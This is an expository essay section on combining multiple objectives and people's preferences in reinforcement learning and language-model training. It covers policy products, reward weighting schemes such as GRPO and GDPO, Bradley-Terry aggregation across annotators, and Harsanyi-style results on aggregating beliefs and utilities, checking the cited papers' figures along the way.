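Adding separately trained values does less harm when each policy still allows actions that suit the others. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained robots to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. When the bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value. For instance, an arm that learns to push a cylinder to a line spreads its pushes along the whole line instead of settling on one spot.

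To combine two skills, they averaged the two optimal Q-functions. The average is still too optimistic, but they proved a limit on the error. If Q* is the optimal Q-function for the averaged reward, then

average of the two Q-functions ≥ Q* ≥ average of the two Q-functions − C

The correction C satisfies a recursion like that of a value function:

C(s,a) = g × expected value of [D(s') + the largest C(s',a') over actions a']

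Here D(s') measures how much the two policies diverge in the next state s'. It is zero if they are identical and infinite if they have no action in common. C is the greatest total disagreement, discounted over time, that the robot could encounter. A second bound limits how much worse the combined policy performs than the best one, by adding up C over the states that the combined policy visits. Haarnoja and colleagues expect this bound to be loose. It is useless for two different deterministic policies, because their divergence is infinite.

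In simulation, they combined a policy for pushing the cylinder to a given horizontal position with one for a given vertical position. The combined policy was about as accurate as one trained on both goals. They also tried the method on a real robot arm that had learned to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. The stacking policy hit the obstacle in all ten trials and stacked the blocks in three, while the avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. These goals were easy to reconcile, since the robot could go around the obstacle and the designers had also rewarded the avoidance policy for approaching the target block.

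Hunt and colleagues looked for harder cases. In one, a moving point can reach a place worth 1 to the first objective only, another worth 1 to the second only, or a third worth 0.75 to both. With equal weights, the third place is best because it averages 0.75, while the others average 0.5. But the first two places lie in roughly the same direction, so both original policies and the policy based on averaged values set off that way. They derived an exact correction to the averaged values, and when the agent learned an estimate of it, the agent went to the third place. However, the agent has to be trained on where the policies will disagree, which gives up some of the convenience of reusing finished skills.

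### Multiplying policies

Choosing with probability proportional to exp(utility) is known as a softmax or Boltzmann policy. If Bob's policy gives output x the probability exp(U_B(x))/Z_B, and Alice's gives it exp(U_A(x))/Z_A, then

P_B(x) × P_A(x) = exp(U_B(x) + U_A(x)) / (Z_B Z_A)

Z_A and Z_B do not depend on x, so rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the softmax policy for the sum of the utilities. If we first raise each policy to a power, we get the softmax policy for a weighted sum. Energy-based models work the same way, with energy as the negative of utility, so multiplying two of them adds their energies.

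Pitis remarks that this common way of composing policies is consistent with Harsanyi's representation. He takes the choice probabilities as given and defines an option's utility as a multiple of the logarithm of its choice weight. But he says that he extends his analysis to softmax policies for practical reasons, and that choosing this way still lacks a clear normative justification. The softmax rule assumes that the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. Suppose Bob picks curry or stew with equal probability. If the robot offers the same stew in a second bowl and treats it as a third option, the rule lowers his chance of picking curry to one third. Choosing in proportion to the odds can also cause avoidable errors. Someone who guesses heads 70% of the time for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time, but she would be right 70% of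 the time if she always guessed heads.

An entropy bonus also makes it harder to cite Harsanyi here. If an agent with such a bonus finds A and B equally good, it does better by its own standard when it randomises between them. If we treat that standard as the aggregate's preferences over lotteries, it violates independence, just as the preference for Diamond's coin toss does. This can happen even when the utilities inside the exponentials satisfy the axioms.

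### Whole outputs and single steps

Multiplying policies adds utilities only if x is a whole output. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of the next token, normalising them, choosing a token and repeating takes much less computation than working with whole outputs. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) distinguishes a global product, which is normalised once per sequence, from a local product, which is normalised at every step.

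To see the difference, suppose a plan has two words, a place and a job. Bob's and Alice's policies both choose the house with probability 0.8 and the garden with probability 0.2. In the house, Bob's policy chooses cooking with probability 0.99 and repairs with probability 0.01, while Alice's reverses these probabilities. In the garden, the only job is weeding.

| Plan | Bob's policy | Alice's policy | Average of the two | Product of whole plans | Product at each step |
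|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, cook | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| House, repair | 0.008 | 0.792 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Garden, weed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

The product of whole plans favours weeding, which neither policy rates as very unlikely. Multiplying at each step almost always leads into the house, where the policies disagree about what to do. This happens because the products are rescaled at each step. After "house", the products for the two jobs add up to only 0.0198, and dividing by this sum makes the house plans about fifty times as likely, relative to weeding, as they should be. After "garden", the sum is 1.

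This is the same mistake as adding optimal values. Bob's policy goes into the house because it would then cook there, and Alice's because it would then do repairs. The exact correction that Hunt and colleagues derived uses the logarithm of this overlap between the policies, carried back from later steps.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the effect in GPT-2, an early language model. They combined its predictions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who were also authors. Compared with the product of whole strings, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a plausible next word after both prompts. They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The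 correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-string product and 0.090 for the token-level product, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Nobody can compute the whole-string product exactly, because there are infinitely many strings. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts at once, reweights each by how well it fits the target distribution, and replaces low-weight texts with copies of higher-weight ones. The approximation approaches the exact product as the number of texts grows. On several text-generation tasks, products did better than averages of the probabilities, and better approximations sometimes improved the results further.

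The correction doesn't always matter. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compares a token-level product with a sequence-level correction on programming problems. Of the 62 problems for which both produced usable Python code, 41 had identical outputs, 15 differed only in details such as variable names, and the other 6 had the same logic on manual review. This is probably because the predictions being combined seldom conflicted later on. Combining two conflicting objectives for an assistant is a harder case.

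### PRISM

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) apply policy multiplication to language models with a method called PRISM. They argue that adding the rewards before training makes conflicting goals compete within each update and leaves the model mediocre at all of them. PRISM instead trains a "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them.

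The derivation starts from a weighted sum. Let M be a reference policy and R_1, ..., R_n the rewards, and let F be a penalty that is large when any reward is low. The aim is to maximise the expected value of w_1R_1 + ... + w_nR_n − vF, less a cost for moving away from M. The best policy is then proportional to

M(x) exp(h [w_1R_1(x) + ... + w_nR_n(x) − vF(x)])

where a larger h means a smaller cost for moving away. If the weights satisfy w_1 + ... + w_n − v = 1, we can share out M among the terms. The result is the product of the positive policies M exp(hR_i), each raised to the power w_i, divided by the negative policy M exp(hF) raised to the power v.

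Despite the paper's title, the ideal policy is therefore the same one you would get by adding the rewards and subtracting the penalty. In Harsanyi's terms, F is an extra objective, like the one for answers that are both helpful and safe. PRISM does change how the model learns, and the designer can adjust the weights after training.

In practice, the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which policy it follows. At each token, PRISM computes the logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) for every prefix and takes their weighted sum, with a negative weight for the negative policy. This multiplies the policies' probabilities token by token, so the result for whole responses is no longer exact. But PRISM also trains its policies on responses generated by the combined policy, much as Russell and Zimdars's subagents learn from the arbitrator's choices.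 When each policy generated its own training responses instead, one measure of accuracy at using software tools fell from 53.5% to 52.5%.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with training on the sum of the rewards, on their product, and on a sum of separately normalised rewards. For science questions, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for the required format. The table gives the percentage of answers that met both requirements on two sets of questions, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA.

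| Model | ScienceQA, best alternative | ScienceQA, PRISM | GPQA, best alternative | GPQA, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 58.0 | 68.5 | 9.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.3 | 76.5 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.0 | 84.1 | 27.5 | 28.6 |

The first model's large gains come mostly from putting more answers in the right format. On GPQA, 81% of its answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 28% for the best alternative, but the share of correct answers rose only from 31% to 33%. For the second model, Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8 points, but this relies on a GPQA average of 58.45, while the three scores being averaged have a mean of 47.62. Using that mean reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

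On tool use, PRISM scored highest on format and on one of two accuracy measures, and matched the best alternative on the other. It also scored slightly higher on helpfulness and harmlessness in three sets of tests. All of these models are small, as are most of the differences, so there is still little evidence that mixing policies beats adding rewards.

The claim that the weights can be adjusted is easier to confirm. With three rewards, for correctness, format and length, Liang and colleagues gave one positive policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each, with 0.05 for the negative policy. The model did best on each measure when the policy for that reward had the largest weight, and changing the weights required no retraining.

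## Weighted sums in language-model training

Developers who have several rewards for a language model, for qualities such as correctness or brevity, usually add them and train on the total. Combining policies that have already been trained is still the exception. Developers also aggregate, less visibly, when they fit one reward model to comparisons from many people, because that single model has to represent everyone who took part. Researchers cite Harsanyi in this second case, where the objectives belong to different people.

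### The usual objective

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write out the standard objective for a prompt x, a response y and rewards r_1, ..., r_n. Training maximises

E[w_1 r_1(x, y) + ... + w_n r_n(x, y)] − b × KL(model, reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model differs from it. To compute it, one divides the new model's probability for a response by the reference model's, takes the logarithm, and averages over the new model's responses. The number b sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

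A whole response counts as one action here, so discounting doesn't apply, and the expected total is the theorem's weighted sum of expected rewards. The penalty doesn't fit the theorem because, like an entropy bonus, it makes a mixture of two equally good models score higher than either one, which violates independence. A designer can still appeal to Harsanyi's theorem if she treats the penalty as a precaution during training and not as part of what she wants.

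*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a production reasoning model that tended to mix languages while working through a problem. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language directly to the reward for accuracy. This slightly lowered performance in its tests, but the company kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier to read. Adding the two rewards directly still sets their relative weight. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer entirely in the wrong language gets the same total as a wrong answer entirely in the intended language.

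Kim and colleagues point out that the effect of a weight is hard to predict. A developer who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that doesn't behave as she intended. Their algorithm, PALM, trains a small set of models so that for any weights, at least one is close to the best. This works because a model's score is linear in the weights, so a model that is best for some weights remains nearly best for similar ones. The developer can then compare how the models behave instead of guessing at weights.

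### When one objective gets worse

A weighted sum of objectives can rise while one of the objectives falls. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). They count it as interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15% of its range while another objective improves.

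In their main experiment, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Under a plain weighted sum, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.36, while the answers became shorter and clearer. When they rewarded accuracy alone, accuracy finished at 0.535. They also compared nine ways of combining objectives with one of their own on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of these 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. The other was the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The most extreme result came from summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while the score for faithfulness rose.

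Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a formula. If s is the total score, a small training step of size h changes the expected value of reward r_m by approximately

h × Cov(r_m, s)

where the covariance is taken over the model's own responses to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. Suppose a model gives long and short answers equally often. Long answers score 0.6 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, and short ones score 0.4 and 1. With weights of 1, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4, and the covariance of accuracy with the total is −0.04. Training makes short answers more common, so accuracy falls.

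The formula covers only one step at a time, and it predicted some declines but not others. In an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it ended slightly below where it started. In the mathematics task, accuracy fell far below its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang also offer a theoretical explanation, in which training can stall if the model gives little probability to the best response, but they provide sufficient conditions for this rather than a measurement.

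Interference alone doesn't show that adding the rewards was a mistake. In the example of long and short answers, equal weights make a full point of brevity worth more than 0.2 points of accuracy, and the trained model reflects that trade-off. Judged by the summed reward, the result is a failure only if training could have reached a model with a higher total.

The same test applies to their remedy, COVER, which tracks each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight while the covariance is below a target. With the highest target they tried, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. Final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Under the original equal weights, that is a small net loss if we leave clarity aside. COVER therefore helps a designer who cares more about accuracy than her original weights implied, but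 it is less clear that it helps a designer who did want equal weights.

### Normalising the total or each reward

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. When developers use several rewards, they usually add up each response's rewards, subtract the group's average total and divide by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

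In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding rewards before normalising them within a group loses information. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, and each reward is either 0 or 1. If one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither, the totals are 2 and 0 and the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71. If the better response earns only one reward, the totals are 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same. GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding, which gives advantages of 1.41 and −1.41 in the first case and 0.71 and −0.71 in the second. It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together.

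*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, similarly objects that responses with different trade-offs but the same total get the same advantage. But a weighted sum is meant to treat such responses alike, so no useful information is lost if the designer stands by her weights. GDPO doesn't always separate them either. Liu and colleagues describe three responses that each earn one point, two of them from one reward and the third from the other. They say that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. The advantages are non-zero for each reward separately, but with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel exactly, so their sum is zero, as it is under GRPO.

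GDPO does change the relative weight of the rewards. Suppose a model writes ten responses, of which one is correct and five have the right format. A response that is correct but badly formatted and one that is wrong but well formatted each earn one point. After GDPO normalises each reward separately, the first has an advantage of 1.90 and the second 0.63, because correctness was rarer and so had a smaller standard deviation. If five responses had been correct and only one well formatted, the two advantages would be swapped. GDPO is thus applying the variance rule for setting weights to the responses the model produces, so the weights differ between prompts and change as the model learns.

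GRPO keeps the designer's ratio of weights within each prompt, but it weights prompts unequally because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small differences. To maximise a fixed weighted sum, one should subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out the division. Liu and colleagues tested all three versions by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools correctly and in a required format. The table gives averages over five runs.

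| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Add, subtract the average, divide (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add, subtract the average | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise each reward, then add (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The version closest to a fixed weighted sum never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, notes that a reward with high variance can dominate a sum even when the others have substantial weights. The result is therefore evidence that the weights suited neither the reward scales nor the training process, but not evidence against every weighted sum.

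Liu and colleagues also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On five sets of problems, training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than training with GRPO in all fifteen comparisons. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten comparisons, tied in one and lower in four. GDPO's largest advantage in accuracy was for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided the loss of accuracy that occurred with GRPO.

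Another experiment was meant to weaken one of these models' preference for short answers. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this change, accuracy on AIME under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. As with the extra objective for answers that are both helpful and safe, the designer changed the list of objectives, here by replacing "short" with "short and correct", but still summed them.

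### Weights that adjust during training

If some rewards are easier to learn than others, a designer may want to change the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that training with fixed weights keeps working on objectives that have stopped improving, and that it can't select some Pareto optimal options. Randomising between options removes much of the second problem in principle, as in the example of the divided evening, but a real network can't represent every mixture.

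One of their methods multiplies the total reward by a factor that grows when the latest version of the model extends the frontier of results reached so far. This leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. They tested the method on Qwen3-8B with three training algorithms and three sets of weights, and compared average accuracy, length and clarity with those from ordinary fixed weights. The method did better on all three measures in four of the nine settings and had mixed results in the other five.

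Their other method shifts weight between objectives according to how much training on each one contributes to overall improvement. They report that it beats fixed weights on every objective in their main experiment. But when Lu and Jiang later tested dynamic weighting, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B-Base still fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls when each objective enters the sum. Training covered fifteen objectives, from ethical compliance to creativity, and began with those that had proved hard in a short trial run. The method adds another objective once scores on the current ones have settled or a time limit has passed, and it never drops one. On held-out tests, it averaged 5.5 points more than the best alternative with Qwen3-0.6B and 5.3 more with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Language models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores.

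Within each stage, STAGE gives more weight to a response's lower scores. With two objectives, a response that scores 1 and 0 gets a combined reward of 0.27, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. Like the expected minimum, this rule violates Pareto indifference. Tong and colleagues warn that putting all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable in meaning.

Changing the weights on a schedule during training need not conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. A designer can judge the finished model by one fixed weighted sum and train with different weights because they produce a model that scores well on that sum sooner. The conflict arises if nobody has chosen a final standard and the schedule alone determines the trade-off.

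### Rewarding answers that are good on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early alternative to adding raw rewards. Their rewards came from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which most developers use for such data, the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

S(r(y) − r(z)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

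S is called the sigmoid function. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 2.2 means a 90% chance.

They call a response good in some respect if it would beat a chosen reference response in that respect. The reference for harmlessness might be a polite refusal. They then replace the reward r with

log S(r − reference reward)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. If the judgements on different qualities are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the response is good on every count. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

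If one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99, the raw rewards add up to about 4.39 for both. The transformed sum is higher for the first response, which is good on both criteria with probability 0.81, against 0.45 for the second. The transform also reduces the value of further gains once a response is good. When the penalty for drift has a weight of 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the trained model about ten times as likely to produce it under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

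Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median response on both. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, and the gap widened as the models moved further from the starting model. In experiments with one reward at a time, the transform also reduced the models' use of shortcuts, such as writing everything as a list or telling people to consult a professional. A larger reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons judged the wins for the combined rewards, so it may make some of the same errors as the rewards used in training.

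If we take the raw rewards as the objectives' utilities, the sum of transformed rewards violates Pareto indifference. For example, a response that ties with the reference on one objective has the same expected raw reward as an even chance of a response that beats it 90% of the time and one that beats it 10% of the time. If the options are equal on every other objective, Pareto indifference requires the aggregate to rank them equally. But the expected transformed reward is −0.69 for the sure response and −1.20 for the gamble, so the aggregate ranks the sure response higher. The aggregate still satisfies the expected utility axioms. If we instead take the transformed rewards as the utilities, the aggregate is an equally weighted sum and meets all of Harsanyi's conditions.

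In either case, the sum rewards being good on every count only when it compares single responses. Suppose L is a coin toss between responses whose chances of being good on each of two counts are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and M is a toss between (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1). The chance of getting a response that is good on both counts is 0.09 under L and 0.41 under M. But the expected sum of logarithms is −2.41 for both, so the sum ranks them equally, as it did the earlier tosses between helpful and safe answers. A designer who wants M to rank higher has to average the product instead of its logarithm.

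### One reward for many people

This section has so far taken each reward as given. Developers often obtain a reward by asking many annotators which of two responses they prefer, pooling the answers and fitting a single Bradley-Terry model. If all annotators had the same utilities apart from random noise, the model would recover those utilities. If their utilities differ, the model fits how often the population picks each response, and it can give a higher reward to a response with lower average utility.

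In an example from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 10 units. A's average utility is 2.3 units lower than B's. But people in the larger group choose A about 73% of the time, because their preference is weak, and those in the smaller group almost never do. Overall, people choose A in 51% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is slightly higher for A. It would still be higher even if the minority preferred B by a thousand units.

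Aouad and colleagues also derive the implicit weights, which nobody chose, in a simple case. They assume that each person's utility is linear in some features of a response, and that the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted reward then points in the same direction as a weighted sum of people's utilities, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. People who choose decisively have less variance, so they get less weight. Under these assumptions, a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because their weight falls only in proportion to the strength of those preferences. Aouad and colleagues claim instead that the influence shrinks to nothing. With a single feature whose differences have a standard deviation of 1, someone whose preference is ten times as strong as another person's has about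 1.9 times the influence.

The proposed sign estimator fits a reward that agrees with as many of the individual choices as possible, regardless of how lopsided the choices are. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the method recovers how the averages rank responses, though not the size of the differences. Under symmetry, two responses with equal average utility each win half the time. Raising one response's average raises its share of wins, so the response that wins most of the comparisons always has the higher average utility. The symmetry assumption fails in the example with two groups, where A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator would also choose A.

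Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real individuals and asked it how likely each person would be to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The usual method's estimate pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. Disagreement with the true average about which response was better fell from about 13% of pairs to less than 8%. This improvement is encouraging because the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, but an error of 41 degrees is still large, and real annotators may differ in ways that a language model doesn't reproduce.

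### Fixed answers and lotteries

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi to justify average utility as the target. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite him for the more modest claim that a social preference must be some weighted sum of individual utilities. They summarise everything a trained model does in deployment as one vector, its impact, so that each person's expected benefit is linear in that vector. The achievable impacts form the convex set of prospects that the theorem requires, and the impact of the best model for given weights lies on the boundary of that set.

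But the theorem also requires utilities that represent each person's preferences over lotteries, and comparisons of fixed answers don't supply them. Suppose Alice picks B over A, and C over B, 73% of the time each. The Bradley-Terry rewards for A, B and C are then 0, 1 and 2. Training on expected reward gives the same score to a model that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C half the time, although nobody asked Alice to compare those two options. If C is an excellent medical answer, B an adequate one and A a dangerous one, she may strongly prefer the model that always gives B. The rewards come from how consistently she chooses between answers, and her attitude to risk could be quite different.

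A developer could ask Alice directly, by showing her samples from two models and having her choose between the models instead of between single answers. The developer could also ask how likely A would have to be for Alice to give up a sure B for a gamble between A and C.

Averaging different people's fitted utilities also raises a problem of scale. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about two responses and care equally about the difference, but Alice reads carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while Bob hurries and picks his 60% of the time. Their fitted utility differences are 2.9 and 0.4, so the average gives Alice about seven times Bob's influence because she read more carefully. Harsanyi's theorem permits these weights, but it permits any others too, so it gives no reason to choose them.

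A developer who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem and has measured people's preferences over lotteries can cite it to justify adding the resulting utilities with some weights. The theorem doesn't justify equal weights, and it doesn't show that fitting one reward function to comparisons pooled from many people adds their utilities.

### What linear reward models can satisfy

Some researchers avoid utilities and ask whether a reward model respects annotators' rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) study two conditions on rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features. Pareto optimality requires a to have a higher reward than b if every annotator ranks a above b. Pairwise majority consistency requires the same if more than half of them do, as long as the majority preferences contain no cycle.

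Nasipuri and colleagues report a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues that fitting such a reward with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a broad class of similar methods, can violate both conditions. The failure of Pareto optimality matters most for anyone who cites Harsanyi. If every annotator prefers a to b, a weighted sum of their utilities with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive, must rank a above b, because every term with a positive weight favours a. So a fitted reward that ranks b above a in that case isn't such a sum, however the utilities are scaled. More flexible reward models don't necessarily help. In 2026 work that Nasipuri and colleagues also describe, Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failures for polynomial rewards of bounded degree. They also found that Pareto optimality holds if the compared pairs cover all directions in feature space evenly. This fits Aouad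 and colleagues' result for normally distributed differences, where the fitted reward was a weighted sum with positive weights.

A utilitarian has no reason to want majority consistency. In the example with two groups, the majority prefers A even though B has a much higher average utility. The sign estimator can meet both standards only because it assumes a symmetry under which the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility.

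Part of the difficulty is geometric, since a linear reward cannot produce every ranking. Suppose three responses a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them c, b, a or the reverse, but it cannot put b first. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore allow a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the conditions. In this example, adding 1.001 to b's reward ranks the responses b, c, a. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method drops enough of those preferences to break the cycle but always keeps the unanimous ones.

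The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so a deployed model can't use them on new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second calculation that also penalizes the linear part of the reward for each comparison it gets wrong, and they deploy only the linear part. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the deployed reward had 16% fewer violations in total than the Bradley-Terry fit. It can still violate both conditions, including unanimity.

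## When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that Alice and Bob compare lotteries with given probabilities, so they can disagree about how good the outcomes are but not about how likely they are. Yet many disagreements are about facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

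To allow for such disagreements, they use a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. The options are acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world but don't assign probabilities to the states. Each person has a utility function over outcomes and her own probabilities for the states, and she prefers the act with the higher expected utility under those probabilities.

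### A duel that both men want

Gilboa and colleagues imagine two men who have agreed to a duel, although either can still back down. Each man's utility is 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, each man's expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight.

If both men use the same probability p that the first man wins, the duel is worth p − 5(1−p) = 6p − 5 to the first man and (1−p) − 5p = 1 − 6p to the second. The first value is positive only if p is above 5/6, and the second only if p is below 1/6, so no single probability makes the duel good for both. The two values add up to −4 for every p. A group that adds the men's utilities with equal weights will therefore reject the duel whatever probability it uses, even though both men want it.

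This kind of agreement is called spurious unanimity. The men both favour the duel only because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society shouldn't treat the men's agreement as a reason in favour of the duel, though they don't argue that society should stop it. They mention a similar case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option, but another comes out better when their utilities and their probabilities are each averaged. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

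### Combining beliefs and tastes at once

Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9, Bob thinks it is 0.1, and their household maximises expected utility using its own probability of rain, q. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts, such as coin tosses, so the household's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's.

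Suppose a plan has the robot do repairs if it rains and nothing otherwise. Alice finds this as good as a lottery with an agreed 0.9 chance of repairs. Bob cares only about dinner and gets none either way, so he is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference, the household must also be indifferent. If repairs are worth 1 to Alice and doing nothing is worth 0, the household values the plan at q times Alice's weight and the lottery at 0.9 times her weight. So either q is 0.9 or Alice's weight is zero. The same argument with dinner in place of repairs shows that either q is 0.1 or Bob's weight is zero. Since q can't be both 0.9 and 0.1, at least one of Alice and Bob must have zero weight.

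Mongin (1995) proves a general result of this kind in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only way to combine several people's Savage preferences into a group preference of the same type is to let one person dictate. Strong Pareto rules out even that, because if the household follows Bob, it is indifferent whenever he is, even when Alice has a preference. The technical restrictions exclude some special cases in which aggregation is possible. For instance, if Alice and Bob had the same utility function, the household could adopt it and average their probabilities.

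In 1979, the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result for groups that combine beliefs and values separately. Replacing expected utility with a more general theory of choice doesn't help much. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) extends the impossibility to a wide class of preferences, except when everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs. According to Peitler and Schlag, utilitarian rules that avoid the impossibility weaken either the group's rationality or the Pareto condition.

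### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues weaken the Pareto condition so that it applies only to lotteries, which they define as acts whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. The group must be indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. The duel is not a lottery, so the group no longer has to follow the men's agreement about it. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the weights on the probabilities adding up to 1.

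The condition applies only where individual beliefs coincide, so it is surprising that it restricts the group's beliefs at all. The proof starts with an event E to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between receiving x if E happens and y otherwise, and receiving y if E happens and x otherwise. The group must be indifferent too, so unless it finds x and y equally good, it must also give E a probability of 1/2. Each event corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the individuals' probabilities for it. If everyone can divide any event of positive probability into less probable ones, these points form a convex set. Gilboa and colleagues use the case of 1/2 to show that the group's probability for an event depends only on the event's point and respects mixtures. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, such a function must be linear.

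The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities. The household could rely on Alice's probabilities for rain because she studies the forecasts, while giving Bob's dinners as much weight as her repairs. As in Harsanyi's theorem, ensuring that the weights are positive requires stronger conditions.

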